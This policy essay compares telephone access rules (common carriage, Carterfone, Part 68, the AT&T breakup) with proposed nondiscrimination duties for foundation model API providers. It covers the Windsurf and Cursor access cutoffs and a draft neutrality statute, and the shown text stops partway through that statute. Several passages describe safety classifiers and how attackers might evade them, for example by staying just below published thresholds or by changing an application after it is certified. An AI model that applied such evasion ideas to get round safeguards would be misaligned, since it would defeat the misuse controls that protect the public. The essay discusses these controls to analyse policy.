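# What Telecom Access and Interconnection Rules Suggest for Governing Foundation Model APIs

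## Foundation model APIs and the telecom duties proposed for them

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that businesses can adapt to many tasks. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their most capable models on machines they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive the model's output. A provider is a company that runs a model and sells API access to it. Some of its customers are access seekers, which are businesses that need another firm's network or model to offer their own products. One example is a startup whose coding assistant sends its users' questions to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic also sells a coding assistant, so it both supplies that startup and competes with it.

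Telephone companies were in a similar position for much of the twentieth century, and some American policy specialists have turned to the rules that governed them. David Lawrence compared the two industries in a 2024 essay, *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, while he was policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University center, went further in his July 2026 testimony to a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). He asked Congress to consider barring providers from unreasonable or unjust discrimination in price, speed or service quality among similarly situated customers. His main example was Anthropic's decision to curtail the access of Windsurf, a coding startup.

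Such a rule would limit providers' control over requests. Providers use this control to prevent dangerous uses, so it helps to know where in the process they exercise it.

### What happens to an API request

The customer first needs an account and a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer whenever its software calls the API. The provider can refuse a customer outright at this stage. In its commercial terms, Anthropic forbids customers to use the service to build a competing product, train competing models or resell access without approval. According to a copy of the terms held by ConductAtlas, Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken those restrictions, or if it sees a risk to the service.

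Providers may also run a know-your-customer check, which verifies who a customer is and what they will use the service for. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that OpenAI's identity check requires a government-issued ID, that each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, and that some organizations are ineligible. Passing this check may not be enough, since OpenAI tells customers that some models need a separate review. Anthropic uses vetted access for its Mythos models, releasing them only to customers it has approved. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Mythos 5 as limited to approved partners and its sibling, Claude Fable 5, as generally available.

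Customers with a key are subject to a rate limit, a ceiling on how much an organization may send in a given period. *Rate limits*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, says the limits are meant to mitigate misuse and manage capacity. Anthropic counts requests per minute and also tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. For the Fable models, the standard limits range from 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute to 13,000 requests and 4 million input tokens. Anthropic automatically places organizations in tiers based on their usage history and account standing, and the largest customers arrange their limits with an account team. Software that exceeds the limit gets an error message and has to wait. The figures are maximums, "not guaranteed minimums", so even a customer who stays within them has no promised level of service. A provider could therefore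 use rate limits to hold a rival back a good deal without refusing it access.

The safety classifier comes next. It is a separate automated check that flags, blocks or reroutes risky requests or outputs. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories for cyber harm, biological harm, attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and requests that could help develop competing AI models ("frontier_llm"). Anthropic warns that legitimate security, life-science and machine-learning work can trigger these classifiers. When a request is blocked, the API returns a normal response marked as a refusal, and the customer can have the API retry the request on a different Claude model. The reply then identifies the model that answered, and the API may send the rest of that conversation directly to the substitute for about an hour.

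Anthropic charges for some of these refusals even when the model has produced nothing. It bills for the biological, competing-model and reasoning categories, where it measures few false alarms, but not for cyber refusals at that stage. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Because the same mechanism screens out both people seeking dangerous laboratory methods and people building a rival model, a regulator who objected to the screening of rivals could not simply order the classifiers turned off. The order would have to specify which categories it covered, and someone would have to check how Anthropic sorts requests into them.

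Approved partners may skip this stage. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline requests, but Mythos 5 does not. Anthropic's decision about a customer's account therefore determines what the customer can later ask for.

A foundation model offered through an API runs on machines the provider controls. Its parameters, the numbers that training produced, stay on those machines, and the provider can replace, adjust or withdraw the model. For example, OpenAI shut down its Videos API on September 24, 2026. Customers who preferred the old service have no copy of the model to keep using.

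The provider can also cut off or alter a model's output. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already sent, and advises the customer to discard the partial answer. Anthropic also offers summaries of a model's reasoning but refuses requests for the full text.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs and leaves them responsible for their own users' conduct. Anthropic does not keep prompts and outputs from most models by default, but it requires 30 days' retention for the Fable and Mythos models and may hold flagged material for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. The two companies' approaches were still diverging in August 2026, when OpenAI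 began testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

A developer loses nearly all of this control when it releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters others can download and run. A business can put such a model on its own servers or rent it from a hosting company. The developer issues no key, sets no rate limit and sees no log. A host may do all of those things, but an unhappy customer can take the same model to another host. Lawrence points out a drawback, which is that users can edit published weights to permit behavior that a closed model would refuse. Access duties and safety controls therefore both apply most naturally to providers that keep their models closed. Ramzanali accepts that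 the two kinds of model need different safety measures and opposes any testing requirement that would amount to a ban on open weights.

### The duties and what they were for

People most often use the label "common carrier", meaning a business that the law obliges to serve all comers on just and reasonable terms. *Common Carriage’s Domain* (Yoo, 2018) identifies two core duties: to serve anyone who makes a reasonable request and not to discriminate. In 1955 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled against Southern Bell for refusing May Pike a telephone on a racial pretext. *Uncommon Carriage* (Reid, 2024) cites the case among the clearer applications of the idea. The problem was exclusion from a service that the customer could not readily get elsewhere.

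A nondiscrimination duty obliges a company to treat similarly situated customers alike in access, price and quality, but not necessarily to serve everybody. Under such a duty, a telephone company could not charge one shop more than its neighbor for the same line. Ramzanali traces the principle back to the telegraph. The 1846 bylaws of Samuel Morse's company included the rule that "the first to come shall be first served", partly to curb speculators who made money by getting news early. Connecticut extended its telegraph rule in 1879 by inserting the words "or telephone". The worry was that whoever controlled the wire could play favorites and decide which of the businesses depending on it would prosper.

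Interconnection is the linking of separate networks so that users of one can reach users of another. A subscriber to a small independent telephone company could call a Bell customer only if the two companies joined their lines. When companies did not connect, people had reason to choose the network with the most subscribers. Lawrence credits this effect with helping the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T, gain its national monopoly before the US government tightened the rules.

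Unbundling is a duty to lease parts of a network separately to competitors, often at a regulated price. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a new telephone company could rent the wire running into a customer's house and supply the remaining equipment itself. Congress was addressing a bottleneck, an input that rivals need and cannot practically obtain elsewhere or build themselves. Few new companies could afford to lay a second wire to every home.

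Structural separation bars a network owner from a market that depends on its network, or lets it enter only through a separate company. AT&T's Bell System had used its control of local lines to shut rivals out of the long-distance and equipment markets. In the 1982 consent decree, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies but kept its long-distance business and its equipment maker, Western Electric. According to Lawrence, the local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986. The separation changed the incentive to favor an affiliate, whereas a nondiscrimination duty only forbids acting on that incentive.

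### How alike the two industries are

Foundation models most resemble telephone networks in their startup costs. Training a foundation model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions, and a telephone network needs a multibillion-dollar investment before it earns anything. Lawrence argues that after this investment, the marginal cost of access (the cost of serving one more user) could be relatively low. This benefits large incumbents because they spread the fixed cost over many customers.

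High fixed costs do not have to lead to monopoly. Three large mobile networks compete in the United States, and Lawrence attributes their regular upgrades more to rivalry between operators than to rules that made them share facilities. This counts against unbundling in particular, because a firm that can lease a competitor's model cheaply has less reason to train its own.

The claim of low marginal cost deserves more doubt than Lawrence gave it in 2024. Producing a model's answer ties up expensive chips, and providers ration that capacity. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, an organization may send the Fable models only a quarter as many input tokens per minute as it may send Claude Opus 5.5. Any duty to serve all comers would have to allow such rationing, and a provider could then blame a shortage when it was really favoring some customers.

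Vertical integration is the other main similarity. Before the breakup, AT&T controlled more than 85 percent of local telephone service, 85 percent of long distance and 82 percent of the equipment market. AI model developers could be tempted to extend their control into related markets even without shares that large, and whether they have market power is a separate question. Lawrence warned that they could control the market for applications through app stores and restrictive licenses. Anthropic's ban on using its service to build competing products is one such restriction, though how much harm it does depends on what else an access seeker can buy.

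The first difference is that a telephone network carries words chosen by its users, while a model composes the words the customer receives. In the passage that Yoo quotes, the US Congress defined telecommunications as the transmission of information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". An answer from Claude does not fit that definition, so a carrier duty for model providers would almost certainly need a new statute. The difference also matters for safety, because a provider whose model writes out a plan for a crime has helped to produce the plan, while a telephone company has only connected the people making it.

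A telephone is also more useful when it can reach people on other networks, which is the classic argument for interconnection. That argument is much weaker for foundation model APIs because a model can answer a question without connecting to another model, except perhaps where AI services have to act on one another's behalf.

Lawrence sees a different self-reinforcing effect in AI, in which a popular model learns from its users, improves, and attracts more of them. This effect is probably weaker for API sales than the essay suggests. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless a customer opts in, and Anthropic promises not to train on retained data without express permission. This reasoning may not apply to consumer chat products.

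Lawrence's last contrast between foundation models and telephone networks is how quickly they change. OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years, while telephone networks move to a new generation once or twice a decade. Regulators who spend several years setting the terms of access to one model could finish after customers have stopped using it.

### Why each duty needs its own test

Reid argues that there is no centuries-old body of law that would supply the details if a legislature declared providers common carriers. Writing about Texas and Florida statutes that restricted content moderation by social media companies, Reid separates three questions that people tend to conflate: which firms count as carriers, what rules those carriers must follow, and what the First Amendment's protection of speech allows.

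Courts and scholars have tried several tests for deciding which firms are common carriers, and each has a flaw. One test covers businesses "affected with the public interest," which describes almost any business. A market power test would exclude trucking and taxi companies, which the law has treated as common carriers despite plenty of competition. Under another popular test, a firm is a carrier if it holds itself out as serving the public without distinction. Reid shows that this is circular, because a firm that discriminates does not hold itself out to everyone, so the rule against discrimination would apply only to firms that already obey it. Anthropic could readily argue that it is not a carrier under this test, since it turns away competitors by contract and limits Mythos to approved partners. Congress can avoid this circularity by naming the covered firms in a statute, which is in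 effect what Ramzanali proposes.

The rules vary just as much. New York's telegraph law of 1848 made companies send messages in the order they arrived, but allowed special arrangements for newspapers' messages to go first. Since 1887, federal law has forbidden only discrimination that is unjust or unreasonable. Telecommunications cases have developed this into a three-part test, which Reid describes as blurred in practice. The complaining customer must have received a service sufficiently like another customer's, on different terms, and the company may then try to show that the difference was reasonable. If the test were applied to a model API, the outcome would depend almost entirely on that justification. A provider that slowed or refused a customer could cite security, scarce chips or suspected misuse, and a regulator would need evidence from inside the provider to tell a good reason from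 a pretext.

Carriers have never had to tolerate every use of their lines. Courts widely let telephone companies cut off illegal gambling operations, and some let them refuse service in advance if they were reasonably certain of an illegal purpose. In 1949 a federal court in Washington distinguished refusing service to a person of bad character, which was unreasonable, from refusing to let the service be used for crime. API providers make a roughly similar distinction when they use classifiers to screen uses and account reviews to screen customers. Under a duty modeled on this case law, providers could mostly keep their classifiers for criminal uses but would face more limits on vetting customers, although much of what providers block, such as exploit development or dangerous biology, may be lawful for the person asking.

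These duties also raise a separate constitutional question. Requiring a provider's model to answer would come closer to compelling speech than requiring a telephone company to carry a caller's words, since the company did not have to compose any. Reid's survey finds no consistent First Amendment doctrine for carriage rules that could settle the question in advance.

Even a duty that is lawful and clearly defined may work badly. Yoo, a critic of applying common carriage to the internet, concludes from the history of common carriage that it works best when the product is a commodity with simple interfaces, the technology is uniform and stable, the network is already built, and demand for each firm's output is steady. Model APIs fit most of these conditions poorly. Models differ in quality, the technology changes within months, and providers are still short of capacity. The interface is harder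 to judge. A customer can often send an identical request to two Claude models, which suggests a fairly simple interface, but some of those models cannot read the reasoning records that others leave in a conversation, and Anthropic's system drops those records when it switches models. Yoo's conditions are a stronger argument against duties that require a regulator to compare quality or set prices than against a narrow ban on cutting off a customer because it has become a rival.

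Whether a given duty suits a model provider depends on how it affects misuse prevention, safety monitoring, market concentration, and regulators' power to have a deployed model changed. To prevent misuse, the provider must still be able to refuse dangerous customers and block dangerous requests. Safety monitoring depends on what the provider may record and how long it may keep the record. A duty may benefit access seekers, but it may also entrench the largest providers by making rivals dependent on them or by imposing costs that only big firms can bear. Regulators have the most power to have a model changed while it runs on its provider's machines, and less once others have copies.

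## Carterfone: opening the telephone network to rival equipment

A business that builds on a model API depends on the provider much as makers of answering machines once depended on AT&T, which for most of the twentieth century refused to let customers attach outside devices to their lines. AT&T's tariff, the schedule of prices and conditions that a carrier files with its regulator, had banned such attachments since 1911. According to History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry, AT&T applied the ban even to a plastic cover on the telephone book in a public booth. Customers who ignored the ban could lose their service. AT&T also owned Western Electric, which made telephone equipment, so it was judging devices that competed with its own.

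### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the conversation. More than 125,000 went into use after 1921. AT&T told sellers and users that its tariff forbade the device, and some distributors stopped selling it. In December 1948 the manufacturer complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service. The FCC sided with AT&T seven years later, ruling that the muffled sound harmed the telephone system.

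The FCC lost on appeal in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the muffled voice affected only the two people in the conversation, and that AT&T did not object to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which had much the same effect. The court concluded that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental." In a footnote, it added that it seemed inherently unfair for AT&T to be able to sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for permission.

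The FCC then ordered AT&T to lift its ban on harmless devices. AT&T's revised tariff of 1957 still prohibited devices that joined a telephone line to another communications system, and the FCC let it take effect. Thomas Carter began selling one such device, the Carterfone, in 1959. An operator placed the telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and the device switched a two-way radio on and off so that the caller could talk to someone in the field.

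AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole telephone system and therefore needed "absolute control" over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. It said outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and the makers of that equipment would resist any improvement to the network that made their products obsolete. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's Common Carrier Bureau, required AT&T to explain exactly what damage the Carterfone would do to the network, rather than what inconvenience it might cause its users.

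The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down AT&T's ban on connecting outside devices to its network. It held that the ban had been unlawful from the start because it covered harmless and harmful devices alike. AT&T could still set reasonable standards and block devices that actually caused harm. It could also revise its standards as it improved the network, and owners of devices that no longer met them would have to have them rebuilt or stop using them.

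### From AT&T's protective equipment to a public standard

The Carterfone decision left AT&T to propose the new rules. The company's new tariff, which took effect in January 1969, required a protective connecting arrangement, a device that AT&T supplied and placed between its line and the customer's equipment. According to the 1978 article *Deregulating Telecommunications*, AT&T often charged more for this device than customers saved by buying their equipment from an independent supplier.

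AT&T also kept for itself nearly all equipment that sent control signals to the network, including the ordinary dial telephone. The US Justice Department asked for a formal investigation of this restriction. In the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969), the majority preferred informal technical conferences, although it had promised them eight months earlier and had not yet held one. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, arguing that when a regulator is slow to approve new products, it helps the companies it regulates hold off competition until they can adapt.

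AT&T's concern about safety did have a basis. The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and an expert panel responded with *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970). In the section *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, the panel found AT&T's limits on signal power and waveform reasonable because signals outside them could interfere with other customers' service. It also warned that uncontrolled interconnection could increase exposure to hazardous voltages.

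Evidence that customers' equipment did more harm than AT&T's own was much weaker. History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II* describes a study of 1,523 problem cases by state regulators, who relied on data from AT&T. They concluded in April 1973 that customers' equipment had reduced the quality of telephone service. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the data did not demonstrate "statistically meaningful differences" between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

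In October 1975 the FCC decided that equipment could connect directly to the telephone network, without AT&T's protective device, if it met published technical criteria. The program's procedures and specifications ran to 112 pages, and AT&T had to certify its own products too. State regulators challenged the program and lost in 1977.

These rules became known as Part 68, after their place in the FCC's regulations. They protect against four harms: electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to telephone company equipment, malfunctions of billing equipment, and worse service for anyone except the device's user and the other party to the call. The exception for those two people follows the reasoning in Hush-A-Phone. A telephone that sounded terrible to its owner could pass because the FCC left quality to consumer protection law and the market, as it explained in its *2000 Biennial Regulatory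 Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000).

Part 68 replaced AT&T's discretion over safety with public criteria. Any manufacturer could design a device to meet them and register it, and the telephone company then had to let customers connect it. Under the current rules, in the eCFR's *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*, a telephone company may still temporarily cut off service if equipment causes harm or if the company reasonably determines that harm is imminent. It must notify the customer, allow a chance to correct the problem, and explain how to complain to the FCC.

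Few people outside the telephone companies understood the network in the 1970s, so the FCC based the test's first criteria largely on the companies' internal standards. Changing the criteria required a formal rulemaking, and the FCC had to grant waivers for newer technology such as DSL internet equipment. By 2000, private laboratories and standards bodies had developed the necessary expertise. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) made them responsible for setting standards and approving equipment, with the FCC as the last resort for disputes.

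### The Computer Inquiries and the breakup

Registration made it harder for AT&T to exclude rivals on safety grounds, but AT&T could still favor its own businesses in other ways, such as subsidizing them with telephone revenue. The FCC took up this problem in the Computer Inquiries, a series of proceedings on the boundary between telephone service and computing. In its 1980 Computer II decision, the FCC distinguished basic service, the plain transmission of information, from enhanced services, which process or store it. AT&T could sell enhanced services and customer equipment only through a separate subsidiary, which needed its own staff and accounts and had to buy transmission on the same published terms as its competitors. AT&T had objected that it would lose the benefits of running the businesses together.

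The FCC accepted much of that objection in its 1986 Computer III decision. It concluded that separation made companies duplicate staff and facilities and had delayed services such as voicemail, which they could provide more efficiently from inside the network. AT&T and the regional Bell companies could now combine the businesses if they followed accounting rules against cross-subsidy and offered rivals connections comparable to their own, including in technical quality, installation and repair. A federal appeals court faulted the FCC's reasoning in 1990 and again in 1994, the second time because the FCC had weakened its plan for opening up the network's components. Computer III is therefore stronger evidence that separation caused duplication and delay than that equal-access duties were an adequate substitute for it.

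The breakup of the Bell System, which AT&T completed at the start of 1984, went further than Computer II. The local telephone companies were grouped into seven independent regional companies. The consent decree required them to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and barred them from making telephone equipment. Computer II had made favoritism easier to detect, but unlike the breakup, it left the incentive for it in place, since a separate subsidiary's profits still go to the parent company.

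### Evidence on equipment makers and patents

Lawrence reports that the number of telephone equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Carterfone is a plausible cause, and the breakup of AT&T came too late to explain the growth. But there is no comparison group to show how many firms would have entered without the decision, and AT&T still required its protective devices for most of the period.

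Lawrence also credits the opening of the network with new inventions, but one example, the answering machine, is doubtful. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected customers afraid of being recorded to use the telephone less. Carterfone's contribution was to let other companies sell such machines to AT&T's customers.

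Western Electric's share of Bell purchases fell from 92 to 58 percent after 1982, more because of the breakup than because of Carterfone. The share measures what the local Bell companies bought for themselves, while Carterfone and Part 68 governed what their customers could attach. Fourteen years after Carterfone, the local companies still bought nearly everything from Western Electric, which was part of the same corporation. Their new independence is the likeliest reason they began to buy more from other suppliers, although this inference too rests on a simple before-and-after comparison. The number of firms making telephone and telegraph apparatus also rose, from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987, but the cause is harder to identify because new entrants could sell to the local companies, to the public under Part 68, or to both.

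Watzinger and Schnitzer's patent study has a stronger design. They compared 232 technology groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 other groups in the same technical subclasses. Patenting followed similar trends in both sets from 1970 until AT&T agreed to the breakup, and then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, US inventors filed about 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison groups (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 31 percent).

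Companies outside the Bell System drove the increase, and firms that already held patents accounted for 63 percent of it. This suggests that a breakup increases innovation more when capable rivals are ready to enter the market. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than a statistical stand-in built from IBM, Kodak and General Electric, but they produced more of the heavily cited ones.

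More patents do not necessarily mean more innovation, because firms may patent more when they face more competitors, so Watzinger and Schnitzer also looked at research spending. At telecommunications companies outside Bell, it rose from 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent in 1983. Computer II is another possible explanation, since it took effect shortly before the breakup. But patents still increased by about 16 percent when software and data patents were excluded, so Computer II's rules on data services are unlikely to be the main cause. The estimate covers the decree as a whole, so it does not show how much of the gain came from splitting up the company and how much from equal access.

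The study also provides weak evidence that Carterfone did not have a large effect on patenting. Patenting in Bell's fields did not outpace the comparison groups during the 1970s, while the FCC was opening the equipment market. The evidence is weak because the data begin after the Carterfone decision and direct connection became available only late in the decade. Opening a market can also have benefits that patent counts don't measure. *The Dynamics Of Productivity In The Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, by Olley and Pakes, found that the industry's productivity grew faster after deregulation. The average plant did not improve any faster, but capital moved to the more productive plants.

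An earlier antitrust remedy had required Bell to license all its patents published by 1956 for free, but it had not opened Bell's network. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation* reports that patenting in the affected fields rose 17 percent, driven by young and small firms in fields where Bell did not remain commercially active. The free licenses apparently did little for Bell's direct competitors, which fits the view that they needed access to its network or its purchasing departments.

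### A registration standard for model APIs

Ramzanali cites Carterfone as a precedent for the nondiscrimination rule proposed for model providers. Lawrence suggests that standardized interfaces could promote competition among applications even if only a few companies make foundation models. Neither specifies what an equivalent of Part 68 would test.

A certifier could fairly easily check that a developer keeps its API key secure and can cut off one abusive user without shutting down everyone else. It could also send dangerous requests through the application and count the harmful answers. Applications with a narrow purpose would be the easiest to certify. A tax tool that sends the model only the figures from a form is fairly similar to a telephone attachment, because its design limits what it can transmit. A general coding assistant would be harder to certify because it passes on almost anything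 its users type.

A standard for customers could cover a company's identity, ownership and professional credentials, as know-your-customer checks do. A certifier could also ask what the company plans to do with the model, but it would have no reliable way to verify the answer or to predict what the company's employees and users will later ask the model to do.

An electrical test is easier because it measures the cause of the harm. Voltage and signal power have numerical limits, and a signal that exceeds them is dangerous no matter who owns the telephone. Testers can check one unit to assess every unit of the same design. The danger of a model's answer depends much more on who receives it. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang can use the same certified application to ask, in the same words, for help finding flaws in the same software.

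People who want to misuse a model can also work around the test. Part 68 mainly had to catch badly designed equipment, but a malicious developer can submit a harmless application for certification and change its software the next day. Manufacturers needed to know the exact voltage limits to comply with them, but publishing the exact threshold of a safety classifier would help attackers stay just below it. A provider could publish the categories it blocks and show the thresholds to an independent examiner in confidence, though developers would then have to trust the examiner.

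Part 68's definition of harm would not be enough for model APIs either. It covers harm to the telephone company, its workers and its other customers, so a telephone could meet the standard even if someone used it to plan a robbery. Under the same definition, a model provider could block attacks on its servers but not requests for help with a biological weapon, whose victims may have no connection to the service.

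Registration therefore could not replace safety classifiers the way it replaced AT&T's protective devices. Once a telephone's own circuits kept its signals within the limits, AT&T's device was redundant. A certified application can still carry a dangerous request, so the provider would need to keep screening requests and probably keep some records. Part 68 is little help in deciding which records to keep, because it lets telephone companies ask what equipment is on a line, and that information does not reveal the content of calls.

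Part 68's procedures would transfer to model APIs better than its technical test. Rules could require a provider that refused an application to identify the specific harm it expected, as Strassburg required of AT&T, and to hold its own products to the same standard. In an emergency, the provider could suspend a customer immediately, then explain why, give the customer a chance to fix the problem and allow an appeal. Some explanations would have to be vague so that they didn't help attackers evade the safeguards, which would leave the provider some room for pretexts.

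The effect on market concentration would depend heavily on who wrote the standard. A regulator without enough expertise might start from the largest providers' internal rules, as the FCC did with the telephone companies' rules, and small developers might struggle to afford the resulting tests. The regulator would also need a faster way to update the tests than Part 68 had.

A registration system need not weaken regulators' power to require changes to a deployed model. The Carterfone decision left AT&T free to alter its network and made the owners of outside devices bear the cost of adapting them. Under the same rule, a certified developer would have no right to keep an old version of a model that its provider or a regulator decided to replace.

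Structural separation would affect providers' safety controls even less. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed it for AI. In a version modeled on Computer II, Anthropic would have to put its coding assistant in a subsidiary that bought access to Claude on the same terms as rival coding tools. Anthropic could still run its classifiers, keep its logs and change the model. The hard part would be drawing the boundary between model and application. The FCC could separate transmission from processing, at least roughly, but a new foundation model may do alone what used to require a separate application. A strict separation might also keep the people who see misuse in the coding assistant from working closely with those who train the model.

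Equal-access duties like those in Computer III would let the two businesses stay together. The regulator would have to compare the price, speed, rate limits and model versions Anthropic gave its own coding assistant with those it gave competitors. If the assistant received faster answers than a rival with similar usage, Anthropic would have to justify the difference.

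## Windsurf's loss of Claude access and the proposed neutrality law

Anthropic faced a complaint about unequal treatment in June 2025, when it withdrew most of the direct access to Claude it sold to Windsurf. Windsurf's coding assistant competed with Anthropic's Claude Code, and news outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy the startup. Two policy researchers later drafted a law that would require providers to treat similar customers alike, and used the dispute to argue for it.

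### The Windsurf cutoff

Windsurf began in 2021 with a tool for semiconductor workloads and moved into AI coding a year later, as Ramzanali and Rajan recount in *AI Neutrality* (2026). By April 2025 it had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. On May 5, the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal.

Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all of its direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf's later owner, Cognition, still publishes, says Windsurf had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity." Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the models, but not enough to meet demand on such short notice. It therefore removed direct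 access for free and trial users, who could still reach Claude with their own API key, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Some users left for competing tools.

Anthropic had already been treating Windsurf differently from rival coding tools. According to Tech.az's *Anthropic has limited direct access to Claude AI models*, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot had direct access to the Claude 4 models from launch day, while Windsurf had to use a more expensive workaround.

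An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing capacity for "sustainable partnerships." Two days after the notice, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a conference, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported that Kaplan described the OpenAI purchase as the main reason and limited computing resources as another. The two reasons are compatible, since a company short of chips has to limit some customers' access, but the shortage does not explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf.

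OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. On July 16, two days after news of Cognition's purchase, Windsurf announced that its paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests ownership mattered more than computing capacity, although Anthropic was also adding capacity from Amazon.

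The cutoff probably did not determine what happened to Windsurf. Ramzanali and Rajan attribute the failure of the OpenAI deal partly to Windsurf's worries about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. The clearest harm was about six weeks of reduced service and the loss of some users. Other startups also learned that a supplier could do the same to them, which may have discouraged some from building on Claude, but nobody has measured this effect.

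### Restrictions on OpenCode, xAI and Cursor

In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. OpenAI had reportedly been using Claude to benchmark its models and test safety responses, which Anthropic considered a breach of its ban on competing uses.

Anthropic imposed two more restrictions in January 2026, both described in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. The first stopped OpenCode and similar coding tools from posing as Claude Code to run on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. One user estimated that a month of heavy subscription use could cost more than $1,000 at API prices, while Anthropic's top plan cost $200. Anthropic said the outside tools caused bugs and usage patterns it could not diagnose, and admitted that its abuse filters had banned some accounts by mistake. The tools could still use the API at the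 metered price.

At about the same time, developers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude in Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. Anthropic had blocked xAI, a Cursor customer, without cutting off Cursor itself.

Anthropic made further changes to the subscription rule. In April 2026 its employee Boris Cherny defended limits on outside tools, saying the company was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API," as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported. A month later, Anthropic let those tools back onto paid plans but charged their use against a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

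OpenAI then made a decision much like Anthropic's. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would wind down Cursor's contract. It proposed a shutoff date of November 12 and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

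Cursor received eleven weeks' notice, the most its contract provided for. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that OpenAI's complaint concerns Cursor's new owner, and that Cursor itself is not accused of misusing the models. Developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys.

Anthropic kept supplying Cursor. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported, and IDC considers this a plausible reason Cursor fared better than Windsurf. If so, a coding startup's access to Claude may depend partly on what its owner can offer Anthropic.

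### The draft statute

Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan, a law and doctoral student at Yale, published their draft in January 2026. Subsection (a) bars providers from "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers and from giving anyone an undue preference. It covers prices, discounts, free trials, speed, rate limits, reliability and access to particular model versions. A provider could still charge more for faster service, as long as it did not use such tiers to discriminate unreasonably.

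This ban also protects independent customers when a provider favors its affiliates. Affiliates are customers that the provider owns, has invested in or partners with, and customers that have invested in the provider. For example, OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI would need a good reason to give Harvey better terms than another legal startup.

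The proposed rule's wording fits Harvey better than it fits Claude Code. Ramzanali and Rajan want the rule to cover a provider's "own uses," but their draft refers to *customers* that the provider owns or operates. Anthropic makes Claude Code itself and does not buy Claude from anyone, so its lawyers could argue that there is no customer to compare with a rival coding tool. Congress could close this gap by naming the provider's own products in the text.

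Subsection (b) bans five practices outright, with no exception for reasonable ones:

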